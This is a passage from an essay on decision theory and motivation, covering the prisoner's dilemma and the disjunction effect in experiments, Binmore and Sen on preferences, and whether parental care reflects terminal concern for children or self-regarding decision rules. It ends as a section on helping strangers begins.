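In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately and invite each to testify against the other. Neither can find out what the other has decided or change his own decision afterwards. Unlike Omega, who could foresee what the traveller would do, each suspect knows only that his partner faces the same choice. The table shows how much each suspect likes each outcome, with the suspect's number first and his partner's second.

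| | Partner stays silent | Partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Suspect testifies | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and testifying "defecting". If the partner cooperates, the suspect gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, but if both suspects reason like this, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by both cooperating.

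### Prison sentences and utilities

*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argued that the usual story illustrates the game badly. The game's payoffs are supposed to be utilities, but the story gives only prison sentences. In Yudkowsky's telling, both suspects face a year in prison, and testifying takes a year off one's own sentence and adds two to the partner's. (His table has 2 in place of 1 for mutual defection.) Someone who cared only about his own sentence would rank the outcomes in the same order as the table. But people have a sense of fairness, honour and sympathy, and Yudkowsky thought they don't really prefer betraying a silent partner to both staying silent. If he is right, their best response to a silent partner is to stay silent too, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. He saw little use in telling students to pretend to be selfish, since people can't do that on request.

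In his replacement, nobody values the other player's outcome. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that can also be made into paperclips. The other player is a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary agent from another universe that wants only more paperclips there. It feels neither pleasure nor pain, and the two sides will never meet again. Each side can grab extra substance, but grabbing destroys some of it. If both hold back, 2 billion people live and the maximizer gains 2 paperclips. If only the humans grab, 3 billion live and it gains none. If only the maximizer grabs, nobody is cured and it gains 3 paperclips. If both grab, 1 billion people live and it gains 1 paperclip. Almost anyone would rather save the third billion than let the maximizer have its 2 paperclips, so people really do have the preferences the game requires.

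The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that the entries in a payoff table should already reflect everything the players care about, including each other. He said game theory texts get this right but students keep misunderstanding it. Yudkowsky replied that this was exactly his complaint, because an example in dollars or years doesn't convey the point.

The dilemma can also arise between players who care about each other. Another commenter found prizes that would produce the same dilemma for players who care half as much about each other as about themselves. Each player still gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator loses 5. The defector's utility is then 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and the cooperator's is −5 + 5 = 0, while mutual cooperation is worth 4.5 to each player and mutual defection 1.5. These are the original utilities multiplied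 by 1.5, so the dilemma is the same. It becomes impossible only if each player cares about the other as much as about himself, since they would then agree about the value of every outcome.

### Two explanations of silence

*The True Prisoner's Dilemma* puts the partner into the utility function. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* suggests instead that the usual table may be correct, and that people stay silent because of how they decide. SilasBarta again offers two theories:

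- **Theory 3a:** People in a literal prisoner's dilemma put positive weight on their own outcome and on their accomplice's, so it would hurt them to see the accomplice go to jail.
- **Theory 3b:** They put weight only on their own outcome, but can use only a decision theory that has survived past social or biological filters.

He adds that you may still care about your friends. He claims that people who act out of caring do the same things as a self-interested being with a good decision theory. Perplexed thought the ordinary explanation was enough, namely that people's real utility functions would include "a hefty penalty for being a rat".

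To see whether the actions really are the same, take the utility function *U = x + w·y* again, where *x* is the suspect's payoff and *y* the partner's. Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating is better when

*3 + 3w > 5, so w > 2/3*

Against a partner who defects, it is better when

*5w > 1 + w, so w > 1/4*

The second threshold is lower because silence towards a defecting partner lowers the suspect's payoff by only 1 and raises the partner's by 4, compared with 2 and 3 when the partner cooperates. An altruist with *w* at one half would therefore behave strangely, cooperating with a defector and defecting on a cooperator.

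Now suppose the suspect cares only about himself and reasons evidentially, treating his own choice as evidence about his partner's. If the chance that they choose alike is *p*, he expects 3*p* from cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) from defecting. Cooperating is better when

*3p > 5 − 4p, so p > 5/7*

or about 71 per cent. The thresholds depend on the payoffs:

| Payoffs (lone defector, both cooperate, both defect, lone cooperator) | *w* needed to cooperate with a cooperator | *w* needed to cooperate with a defector | Chance of choosing alike that a self-regarding evidential reasoner needs |
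|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 5/7 |
| 5, 3, 2, 0 (Yudkowsky's table) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 85, 75, 30, 25 (a game from the experiments below) | 1/5 | 1/11 | 4/7 |

Daley and Sadowski (2017) formally modeled this kind of reasoning, which they call magical thinking. Each player believes that with probability *α* the opponent's action will match his own, and that otherwise the opponent chooses independently. When *α* is zero, he is the ordinary player of game theory. If he thinks an independent opponent is equally likely to do either, he cooperates in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game when *α* exceeds 3/7. At that threshold, the total chance of a match is 5/7, as before. Like *w*, *α* is a free parameter, but it describes the player, not the game, so the same value has to account for his choices when the payoffs change.

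Commenters on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* had already disagreed about whether one can expect a partner to make the same choice without influencing it. One saw no reason to cooperate with the paperclip maximizer unless one's decision caused it to cooperate too. Another replied that identical computers a light year apart would reach the same result, like the two calculators in Yudkowsky and Soares's example. That seems right for identical computers, but it's much less clear that a human and a paperclip maximizer would be running the same computation. To cooperate, an evidential reasoner would need to be more than 75 per cent sure that the maximizer would match her choice.

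The two accounts make different predictions once the suspect learns what his partner has done. An altruist with *w* above one quarter stays silent even after hearing that the partner has testified. A self-regarding evidential reasoner testifies whether he hears that the partner testified or stayed silent, because his own choice no longer tells him anything about the partner's. A functional reasoner should do the same, provided the partner's choice didn't depend on a forecast of what the reasoner would do after hearing the news.

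### What players did when they knew the other's move

*Thinking through Uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) reports an experiment that allows this comparison. Participants played a series of prisoner's dilemmas for points, with no feedback on the results, and were told that they faced a different student each time. Each dilemma came up in three forms. Before choosing, the participant learned that the other student had cooperated, learned that the other had defected, or learned nothing about the other's move.

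Participants cooperated in 37 per cent of games when they didn't know the other player's move, 16 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 3 per cent when they knew the other had defected.

This is a serious problem for a fixed other-regarding term. With payoffs of 85, 75, 30 and 25, anyone with *w* above 1/5 should cooperate with a known cooperator, and anyone with *w* above 1/11 should cooperate with a known defector. Anyone who meets the first threshold also meets the second, so people should cooperate with defectors at least as often as with cooperators. Shafir and Tversky found that people cooperated about five times as often with cooperators. A weight that falls when the partner behaves badly would help, and is closer to how people ordinarily think about loyalty.

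A weight that depends on the partner's behaviour still can't explain the 37 per cent. Someone who would defect against either a cooperator or a defector should also defect when he doesn't know which he faces. This is Savage's sure-thing principle, and it holds here for any utility function that ranks the four outcomes the same way in all three conditions, as long as the player's choice doesn't change his estimate of the partner's. Adding sympathy, a taste for fairness or Perplexed's penalty for being a rat to the function doesn't change this.

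In at least 18 per cent of cases, participants broke the principle by cooperating when they didn't know the other player's move and defecting when they learned it, whatever it was. They cooperated with a known cooperator in 16 per cent of cases and with a known defector in 3 per cent. Even if no participant ever did both in the same game, these cases could account for only 19 of the 37 percentage points of cooperation when the other's move was unknown, leaving 18.

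This is what a self-regarding evidential reasoner would do if she thought a match was likely enough. In the game just described, she needs a probability above 4/7, or 57 per cent. Someone with no idea how common cooperation is could plausibly believe this by treating her own choice as a sample of one. If she considers every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely beforehand, her chance of matching a random stranger is two thirds, which is enough for the 85, 75, 30, 25 game but not for the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. The belief would have been wrong if the other students behaved like the participants, because a cooperator would then have met another cooperator only 37 per cent of the time.

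The evidential account also leaves some cooperation unexplained. Of the participants who knew that the other student had cooperated, 16 per cent cooperated too, though they gave up 10 points to give the other student 50 and had nothing to gain. Only 3 per cent cooperated with known defectors, and some of those may have made a mistake. Returning a favour explains the difference better than an evidential rule does.

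### Other reasons for cooperating in ignorance

Researchers call this pattern, in which people make one choice when they don't know a fact and the opposite choice once they learn it, whatever it turns out to be, the disjunction effect. It also occurs when there is no partner to cooperate with. As Nasu and Maruyama (2026) recount in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, Tversky and Shafir asked people to imagine that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. Most would play again if told they had won, and most would if told they had lost, but most declined when they didn't know the result.

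Shafir and Tversky's own explanation was that people look for a reason to choose. A player who knows that the other has cooperated can defect to get the highest payoff, and one who knows that the other has defected can defect to avoid the lowest payoff and to punish. A player who doesn't know what the other has done has no such definite reason. They also suggested that uncertainty makes people look at the whole table, where mutual cooperation stands out as the best joint result. Finally, they proposed "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the other player's, although they know it can't. Quasi-magical thinking comes closest to Theory 3b, but the other two explanations don't require any belief about matching choices.

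Several other researchers have found the effect. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, asked participants to predict the other player's move instead of telling them what it was. She found the effect in the original dilemma, in an asymmetric version and in a game that wasn't a dilemma. The last result is hard to reconcile with an explanation that depends on the special attraction of mutual cooperation.

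In *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hristova and Grinberg (2010) replaced the other student with a computer. This is fairly close to Yudkowsky's true dilemma, since few people care how many points a computer wins. They told participants that the computer was trying to maximise its payoff, and gave prizes to the three highest scorers. Some dilemmas had round payoffs such as 90, 80, 30 and 20, and others had more awkward ones such as 91, 83, 34 and 22. In a second experiment, they also told a new group of participants that the computer had fixed all its moves before the session began.

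| Cooperation rate | Other's move unknown | Other known to have cooperated | Other known to have defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky, against students | 37% | 16% | 3% |
| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward payoffs | 27% | 11% | 12% |
| The same, round payoffs | 20% | 16% | 6% |
| Told that moves were fixed in advance, awkward payoffs | 21% | 12% | 7% |
| Told that moves were fixed in advance, round payoffs | 14% | 16% | 10% |

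When participants didn't know a computer's move, they cooperated with it in 27 per cent of the games with awkward payoffs. Concern for the partner can't plausibly explain this, so a similar rate among human players isn't good evidence of concern either. Cooperation under uncertainty was less common when the payoffs were round numbers, and Hristova and Grinberg concluded that the difficulty of working through the payoff table was a major cause of the effect.

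Telling people that the moves were fixed also reduced cooperation under uncertainty, by six percentage points for each kind of payoff. Hristova and Grinberg interpreted this as a suppression of quasi-magical thinking. If so, it's a mixed result for Theory 3b. An evidential reasoner shouldn't care when the computer chose, any more than she cares that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has already filled the box. People who stop cooperating on hearing that the moves are fixed seem to have had some vague idea of influencing them. But the experiments had only 33 and 27 participants, and six points is a small difference between groups of that size.

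A purely selfish player might also cooperate because he takes shortcuts. *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games* (Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues, 2019) models a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. He decides by comparing one imagined result of cooperating with one of defecting, without making sure that the other player does the same thing in both. If cooperating yields 75 when the other player cooperates and 25 when he defects, and defecting yields 85 or 30 respectively, three of the four possible comparisons favour defecting, but comparing 75 with 30 favours cooperating.

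In the model, larger differences come to mind more often. If the chance of each coming to mind is proportional to its size in points (10, 60, 5 and 45), the player cooperates 45/120 of the time, or 37.5 per cent. The full model also gives extra points diminishing value, but this barely changes the figure. Once he knows the other's move, only one comparison is left, and defecting gives more points. A player who expected the other to match him would also compare 75 with 30, so confusion about the table can look just like reasoning that the two players' choices are correlated.

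Nobandegani and colleagues say that their model explains 98 per cent of the variance in another set of eleven dilemmas, in which only the payoff for mutual defection changed. The model's predictions rise and fall with people's cooperation rates, but in their plot people's rates run from roughly 20 to 70 per cent, while the model's stay below about 30. Concern for others, or something else that makes people cooperate more, could explain the gap.

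Other models are flexible enough to fit almost any result. *Manipulating decision making of typical agents* (2014) uses mathematics from quantum theory to combine the cooperation rates in the two informed conditions. The model adds 25 percentage points to their average of about 10 per cent, giving 35 per cent, compared with the observed 37. Nasu and Maruyama get the same pattern from ordinary probability by allowing players to be unsure what the other will do. For example, if 60 per cent are unsure and the rest are evenly split between expecting cooperation and expecting defection, the overall defection rate is 63 per cent when about 45 per cent of the unsure players defect. Nasu and Maruyama prove that their model can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. Their model shows that the results don't violate the laws of probability, but it doesn't explain why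 an unsure player would cooperate.

Players don't always respond so strongly to information. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), participants chose in sequence, and cooperation didn't differ significantly whether they saw that all, some or none of a sample of earlier players had cooperated. But even a selfish player may have reason to cooperate after others have defected, in the hope of influencing later players.

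People don't behave like textbook egoists even when their partner is a computer. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that they knew would follow the "Grim" strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Only 1 to 3 per cent of participants behaved exactly as rational choice theory predicts for someone with no concern for the opponent. A repeated game is harder than a single one, but the result makes it risky to treat every departure from selfish play as evidence of what people value.

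### Whether the payoffs already contain every motive

Ken Binmore, an economist and game theorist, has turned Hanson's point about payoff tables into a strict doctrine. In *Playing Fair* (1994) and later books, he treats payoffs as revealed preferences. On his view, a player doesn't defect on a cooperator because 5 is more than 3. We write 5 and 3 because he would defect if he knew that the other was going to cooperate. We write 1 and 0 because he would also defect on a known defector. Whatever sympathy or sense of honour he has already affects these choices, and therefore the numbers. To say that he cooperates out of sympathy in a true prisoner's dilemma is a contradiction. If sympathy made him cooperate, we should have written different numbers. (Binmore has also challenged Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt over the other-regarding terms that they fit to bargaining experiments.)

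Binmore uses the sure-thing principle to infer the uninformed choice from the two informed ones, but Shafir and Tversky's participants often violated that principle. They defected when they knew the other player had cooperated and when they knew the other player had defected, as the table requires, but cooperated when they didn't know. Binmore can reply that his theory is about consistent players and that these people were inconsistent. An analyst could also restore consistency by counting "defecting on someone whose move I know" as a different outcome from "defecting on someone whose move I don't know", much as Sen's dinner guest became consistent when we redescribed the apples. But then we could no longer infer anything about the uninformed choice from the informed ones.

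Theory 3b survives Binmore's argument if the player reasons evidentially. The numbers in the table come from the choices he makes when he knows what his partner has chosen. When he doesn't know, he cooperates because he thinks his choice is evidence about his partner's. Binmore rejects this reasoning as "the fallacy of the twins". If two players are so alike that they must choose alike, he argues, then only two of the four outcomes are possible and they aren't playing the prisoner's dilemma. This is a fair objection to players who are certain to match, but it is less effective against someone who thinks a match is 80 per cent likely, because all four outcomes are still possible for her. Binmore would still insist that she treat her partner's choice as independent of her own, but causal and evidential reasoners disagree about whether she should.

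In *Rational Fools* (1977), well before Binmore's book, Sen had objected to the underlying idea of preference. If whatever a person chooses counts as what he prefers, and whatever he prefers counts as serving his interests, then everyone who chooses consistently is an egoist by definition. Sen distinguished two motives that this definition treats as one. With sympathy, another person's suffering makes you feel worse, so helping him also helps you. With commitment, you act against the suffering because you think it is wrong, even if you would be better off doing something else. Sen thought that behaviour based on sympathy was in an important sense egoistic, whereas with commitment, what someone chooses can differ from what is good for him.

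A suspect who stays silent because he couldn't bear to see his friend in jail acts from sympathy, and a term like *w·y* describes him fairly well. A suspect who stays silent because he thinks informing is wrong may be acting from commitment. If the numbers in the table measure this second suspect's personal welfare, he is in a prisoner's dilemma and he cooperates. Binmore would give him different numbers and say that he is playing another game. Someone who uses the welfare numbers could agree with Binmore about everything the suspect will do and still disagree about whether a utility function should describe his welfare or only his choices.

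Further observation could help separate sympathy from commitment. Suppose the suspect learns that his friend has received a full pardon, so nothing he says can affect the friend's sentence. If sympathy was his only reason for silence, he should now testify and take the shorter sentence. If he thinks informing is wrong, he may still refuse. Neither motive explains Shafir and Tversky's main result, however. A person committed to doing his part would have more reason to cooperate after learning that the other player had cooperated, but participants cooperated less than half as often when they knew this as when they did not know the other player's choice.

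## Parents who put their children first

The students in Shafir and Tversky's experiment gave up a few points for a stranger. Parents give up money, sleep and years of attention for a child who may never repay them. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* applies the argument about the hitchhiker to parents, again with two theories:

- **Theory 2a:** Parents' utility functions put positive weight on their own welfare and on their children's.
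- **Theory 2b:** Parents' utility functions put positive weight only on their own welfare, but parents can use only decision rules capable of surviving natural selection.

SilasBarta put three exclamation marks after "only themselves" and told one commenter that he wasn't denying the love parents feel. He preferred 2b because of the maxim that one should never assume more terminal values than necessary. Perplexed saw no need for 2b. He thought parents clearly include their children's welfare in their utility functions, and that ordinary decision theory then explains their choices.

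The maxim supports 2b only if a parent with no terminal concern for the child really would look after it.

### Natural selection in Omega's place

SilasBarta compares natural selection to Omega, and the mind that genes build in each generation to the hitchhiker. Parents who don't look after their young leave few descendants, so nearly everyone alive comes from a long line of parents who did. He argues that an organism that didn't regard caring for its offspring as optimal would not be here.

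One commenter argued that parenthood doesn't fit the hitchhiker story. Omega examines the traveller, rescues him and then collects the money. Nobody examines parents in advance, and their care goes to a child who has done nothing for them. SilasBarta replied that natural selection doesn't have to be an agent, or the same party throughout, as long as it has the same effect as Omega.

The parent's case isn't quite the same as the hitchhiker's, because the loss falls on someone else. A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay dies in the desert. If a woman whose mother looked after her neglects her own baby, the baby dies and she keeps her time and money. Natural selection removes her descendants, but according to 2b she doesn't care about them for their own sake. A self-regarding parent therefore has a reason to care for her baby only if her own upbringing somehow depended on what she decides now.

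If mothers and daughters decide alike, what a mother received as a child might depend on what she now chooses for her own children. Another commenter imagined a parent choosing between a small prize for herself and a much larger one for her children, who will probably resemble her and may one day face the same choice. A child who later chooses the larger prize for her own children is more likely to have received one herself. Even this commenter called the case "not quite" Parfit's hitchhiker, and someone replied that the parallel seemed weak.

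Functional decision theory makes the parallel more exact. Suppose the daughter believes that her mother's decision came from the same function as her own, with the same output with probability *p*. When she imagines neglecting her baby, she must also imagine that her mother probably neglected her. If her life is worth *V* to her and caring for the baby costs *c*, the calculation is the same as the hitchhiker's, and she should provide care whenever

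*c < V × (2p − 1) / p*

If care costs three tenths of what her life is worth to her, *p* must be above about 0.59.

So at least one decision rule can make a selfish parent look after a child, but only under narrow conditions. An evidential reasoner would not provide care, since she already knows that her mother raised her. Nor would a functional reasoner if all she shares with her mother is a gene that inclines them both to care. That gene would be like the lesion in the smoking problem, which affects people's choices but doesn't work by predicting them. Functional decision theory does have the property that 2b requires under those narrow conditions, so the commenter who doubted that any decision theory yet proposed had it was perhaps overstating a little.

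The functional rule also has an unwelcome implication. The daughter owes her existence to her mother's decision to have a child as well as to her decision to look after it. If the two of them decide alike, the daughter should have children herself, even if she expects them to make her miserable. (The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has used a similar case as an objection to functional decision theory.)

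### Reluctant parents and neglected children

Many adults don't want children, and some of them become devoted parents after an accidental pregnancy, as SilasBarta mentioned in the comments. Another commenter said the existence of adults who don't want children had persuaded him to accept 2b. He reasoned that if concern for children were a terminal value, we wouldn't expect to find adults of breeding age who wanted none.

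But someone can care about any children he has without wanting to have any. Suppose raising a child would reduce a man's utility by 40 units because he would have less money and freedom. His utility function also adds 20 for a child of his who thrives and subtracts 100 for one who is neglected.

| Outcome | His utility |
|---|---|
| No child | 0 |
| A child he looks after | 20 − 40 = −20 |
| A child he neglects | −100 |

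He would rather not have a child, but if one is born he looks after it. His utility function is the same before and after the birth. Perplexed argued more generally that a utility function ranks states of the world, and that a birth changes the state of the world. He added that some parents report a dramatic change of outlook at their baby's first smile. He compared this to tasting garlic ice cream for the first time and discovering what one likes.

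The drawback of this explanation is that 20 and −100 are free parameters, which can easily be chosen to fit. But 2b doesn't explain reluctant parents any better. A rule that makes people care for children because their own existence depended on such care should also make them want to have children. SilasBarta himself described the acausal link as favouring "producing and caring for" children, and he conceded that none of the facts raised in the exchange seemed to separate the two explanations.

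One commenter proposed a more promising test, noting that hitchhikers don't pay Nomega, the predictor that never gave them a ride. If parents make sacrifices for their children although their own parents made none for them, he argued, the parallel with the hitchhiker is poor and 2a fits better. SilasBarta agreed about the first parent in a species to care for its young, whose behaviour must have come from some random change in its psychology. But if caring improved fitness, later generations would inherit it, and he thought 2b explained their behaviour with fewer assumptions.

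But by his own account, the later generations care "with the same psychological impetus as the first one". The first caring mother had no acausal reason to care, since nobody had cared for her. If she was moved by a plain desire for her offspring to be well, and her descendants inherited her motive, they have that desire too.

The test also applies to individual people. A man whose parents abandoned him and whose aunt raised him has no reason to think that his existence depended on his parents' deciding to look after him, since he is alive without their care. If he is as devoted to his children as other fathers are, he isn't following the self-regarding rule, at least not by reasoning about his own upbringing. SilasBarta could answer that the man inherited the disposition from ancestors who did raise their children. That probably explains where the disposition came from, but it leaves open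 whether the disposition includes a desire for the children's welfare.

### Why care evolved and what motivates it

Perplexed at first found it strange to explain parental care with a story about Omega, because Darwinians had always taken it for granted that animals look after their offspring. What did need explaining was help for other relatives. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton gave an explanation that covers both. Under what biologists now call Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when

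*r × b > c*

where *c* is the number of offspring that the helper gives up and *b* is the number of extra offspring that the relative has as a result. The relatedness *r* is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of a given gene. It is one half between parent and child or between full siblings, one quarter between half-siblings and one eighth between first cousins.

Suppose a bird can give up one chick of her own to help a sister raise three more. For a full sister, *r × b* is 1.5, which is more than 1, so genes for helping will tend to spread. For a half-sister it is 0.75, so they won't. Now suppose she can save one of her own fledglings from a hawk, but the risk to herself means she will have 0.4 fewer future chicks on average. If the fledgling would otherwise die, and would have one chick on average if it lived, then *r × b* is 0.5, which is more than 0.4, so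 selection favours the rescue. It would not if the risk meant 0.6 fewer chicks.

Birds don't work this out. A mother who attacks a hawk might want her fledgling to be safe, might only want its alarm calls to stop, or might be acting by reflex and want nothing. Hamilton's rule gives the same result in each case because it compares the effects of behaviour on the number of gene copies.

In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, the philosopher Stich (2006) distinguishes two meanings of "altruism". Behaviour is evolutionarily altruistic if it lowers an organism's own inclusive fitness (roughly, the number of copies of its genes in later generations) and raises another's. Behaviour is psychologically altruistic if its motives include a terminal desire for another's well-being. (Philosophers in this debate usually call terminal desires "ultimate", a word biologists use for evolutionary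 explanations.) Even a plant can be evolutionarily altruistic, although it has no desires. A mother who wants her child to be well for its own sake is psychologically altruistic, but usually not evolutionarily altruistic, because her care helps to spread her genes.

This distinction creates a problem for Theory 2b. Natural selection explains why parents have whatever motives they have, but we can't infer those motives from the claim that "parents can use only decision rules capable of surviving natural selection". One commenter thought SilasBarta was looking for a human decision theory that would carry out the genes' utility function. Caring for children serves a kind of self-interest if the "self" is a gene, but it doesn't follow that the parent is self-interested, any more than someone who enjoys a cake must be eating it for the energy.

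SilasBarta acknowledged this distinction. He agreed that evolution could have produced caring behaviour either by putting children into the utility function or by giving parents a rule that acts as if it recognised acausal links. He also granted that love is what moves a parent to act, but argued that the feeling of love, like the hitchhiker's gratitude, may be how the rule operates. We eat ripe fruit because it is sweet, without thinking about the energy our ancestors needed from it. He suggested that love similarly moves parents to do what a self-interested agent with a good decision theory would do, without their thinking about acausal links.

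Whether this rescues 2b depends on what makes a desire terminal. Stich describes practical reasoning as a process in which a desire and a belief produce a further desire. For example, a woman who wants to stay dry and believes an umbrella will keep her dry comes to want an umbrella. Desires that arise this way are instrumental, and a desire is terminal if no such reasoning produces or sustains it. A parent whose love makes her want her child to be well, without any reasoning from another desire, therefore wants it terminally. So 2b turns into 2a, just as 1b with gratitude turned into 1a. A behaviourist about preferences can avoid this conclusion, but only by giving up the claim that 2b reveals what parents really value.

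SilasBarta also conceded to a commenter that the general machinery for recognising acausal links need not be what motivates parents to care for their children, and probably isn't. This weakens his argument that one decision rule could replace many terminal values. If separate machinery motivates parents, 2b also needs an extra component for parental care, so leaving that care out of the utility function makes the explanation only slightly simpler.

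### Psychological egoism

Theory 2b keeps a self-regarding utility function and changes the decision rule. Psychological egoism, an older view on which all our terminal desires concern ourselves, keeps the ordinary decision rule and adds beliefs. Hedonists, the best-known egoists, hold that our only terminal desires are for pleasure and the avoidance of pain. They accept that a mother wants her child to be well but hold that she wants it only because of how she will feel. The opposing view is that people want pleasure for its own sake but sometimes also want other people's welfare for its own sake. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson call this motivational pluralism in *Unto Others* (1998).

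The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* lists parsimony as one of the philosophical arguments for egoism. Everyone agrees that people want to feel pleasure and avoid pain. The egoist explains all behaviour with this one kind of terminal desire, while the pluralist needs a second kind. If both explanations fit what people do, by Occam's razor we should prefer the egoist's.

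Sober and Wilson answer that this counts only desires. A mother who helps her child for the sake of her own feelings must also believe that those feelings depend on the child's welfare, and the pluralist doesn't need to attribute this belief to her. Stich describes two versions of the hedonist account in enough detail to count their parts. In Future Pain Hedonism, the mother expects to feel bad later if she doesn't help. In Current Pain Hedonism, she already feels bad because her child needs help, and she helps in order to stop feeling bad.

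| | Pluralism | Future Pain Hedonism | Current Pain Hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal desires | Her own pleasure and freedom from pain; helping her child | Her own pleasure and freedom from pain | Her own pleasure and freedom from pain |
| Instrumental desire to help her child | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Beliefs about her own feelings | None needed | "If I don't help, I will feel bad" | "I feel bad because my child needs help"; "If I help, I will stop feeling bad" |
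| Distress when her child needs help | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

All three accounts include a desire to help the child. The hedonist treats that desire as instrumental rather than terminal and adds at least one belief to support it, so by this count egoism requires more assumptions.

An egoist could reply that most parents believe they would feel terrible if they neglected their child. If both sides have to accept that belief anyway, it counts against neither, by the rule in SilasBarta's footnote. This is a fair reply about the belief, but it doesn't explain why neglect would feel so bad. The pluralist can say that the mother wants her child to be well and is distressed when it isn't. The egoist also has to make an assumption, that the child's troubles affect the mother's feelings directly, without any desire for the child's welfare.

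Watching parents more closely may not resolve the dispute. A father who buys life insurance won't be there when his children spend the money, so he seems to want them to have it for their own sake. But the egoist can say that the father is buying himself peace of mind today. *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* (Brunero, 2002) reports Sober and Wilson's view that one can always invent an "internal reward" of this kind, and that social psychologists have therefore been unable to prove that altruistic desires exist. Sober and Wilson turned to evolution for evidence instead.

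### Which motive would make care more reliable

Sober and Wilson ask which motive natural selection was most likely to produce, given that human parents had to look after their children for years. They don't infer unselfish motives from the fact that parental care evolved, because that would repeat the confusion about Hamilton's rule. In the three designs they consider, parents want their children's welfare terminally, want only pleasure but feel good when their children do well, or have both motives.

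They compare the designs on three criteria: whether the necessary variation was available in an ancestral population, how reliably the design produces care, and how much energy it takes to build and run. They see no reason to think that altruistic motives were less likely to be available or took more energy to maintain. (On availability, a commenter on SilasBarta's post similarly suggested that short-sighted evolution had made a "quick hack" to the utility function instead of improving the decision theory.) They argue that altruistic motives produce care more reliably, and Stich discusses four of their arguments.

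A hedonist parent helps only if learning of the child's trouble produces distress, which it will sometimes fail to do. The feelings must also be strong enough. Seeing one's children do well has to bring more pleasure than eating chocolate ice cream, and Sober and Wilson say that this "may require some tricky engineering".

Stich accepts both points but doesn't think they favour altruism, because we evolved to rely on feelings for other vital jobs. We run from a tiger because we are afraid, and the fear has to be much stronger than any worry about stubbing a toe on the way. Natural selection could have given us a terminal desire to take protective action whenever we believe we are in danger, but it gave us fear instead. He also reports the philosopher Edouard Machery's point that altruistic parents have other terminal desires, so evolution would also have had to tune the strength of their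 concern for their children.

Sober and Wilson's third argument is that having both motives is better than having one, because a second control system can work when the first fails. If each motive alone made a parent help on 95 out of 100 occasions, and they failed independently, both would fail only once in 400. Stich replies that backup systems have drawbacks and that natural selection often does without them. Humans, for example, have no spare heart or liver. Sober and Wilson would need to show that the extra reliability outweighs the drawbacks.

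Stich takes the fourth argument more seriously. A father might get up every night with a colicky baby because he believes that this will make him feel better, only to feel worse after three weeks. If he cares only about his own feelings and learns from experience, he should begin to doubt that helping improves them, and his desire to help should weaken. If he wants the baby to be well for its own sake, his desire doesn't depend on that belief. As Stich points out, one disappointment isn't enough to undermine the belief, since the father may conclude that he chose the wrong way of helping. But misleading evidence or a mistaken theory could also undermine it, and parental care would then collapse. This looks like a good reason to expect natural selection to have made the desire terminal.

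Stich replies that the link between helping and feeling better could be a sub-doxastic state rather than an ordinary belief. Sub-doxastic states are belief-like states that reasoning hardly touches and that we usually can't find by introspection. If Noam Chomsky is right, for example, speakers follow grammatical rules that they can't state, even if they hold a mistaken theory of grammar. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke have proposed that children are born with assumptions about physical objects that continue to influence them after they have learned better. If the state "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad" were as hard to dislodge as these, the father would keep getting up at night whatever he learned about his own feelings. His desire to help would still be instrumental, but it would be as dependable as a terminal one, so altruism would have no advantage in reliability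 for natural selection to favor.

Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson's argument leaves open the possibility that parents are egoists. He later added, in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, that looking for an evolutionary explanation may be premature when it is far from clear that psychological altruism exists.

This defence, however, weakens the parsimony argument, which was appealing because egoism seemed to need so few assumptions. A hedonist who adopts it has to assume both an instrumental desire to help the child and a special state, insulated from evidence, that keeps the desire in place. We know from language that such states are possible, but Stich offers no direct evidence that parental care involves one. Anyone who prefers the explanation with fewer assumptions should probably choose the terminal desire.

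The same state could give Theory 2b something like the mechanism it lacks. A parent in that state would value only her own welfare yet reliably put her child first, for a reason that natural selection gave her and that she couldn't see. But the state concerns an ordinary causal link between neglecting a child and feeling bad afterwards, so she wouldn't need an unusual decision rule.

Such a parent would be hard to tell from an altruistic one by her choices. Suppose someone offers her a pill that will painlessly remove all her distress about her child, with much less trouble than helping would take. A parent who values her child's welfare terminally will refuse it, at least if taking it means that the child goes without help. A Current Pain hedonist should take it, even if her belief that helping brings relief is unshakeable, because the pill brings relief too. A Future Pain hedonist might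 still refuse, if nothing could persuade her that she would feel all right after leaving her child without help. Offering a parent enormous pleasure in return for neglecting her child wouldn't show whether she is an altruist either, since a pluralist also wants pleasure and may accept if offered enough of it.

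## Helping a stranger in distress: experiments on people and rats

Nobody has a pill that painlessly removes a parent's distress about her child, but an experimenter can run a similar test by giving someone who is watching a stranger suffer an easy way to stop watching. If the watcher would help only to relieve her own feelings, she should leave, because leaving is easier than helping. If she wants the stranger's suffering to end for its own sake, leaving won't give her what she wants.

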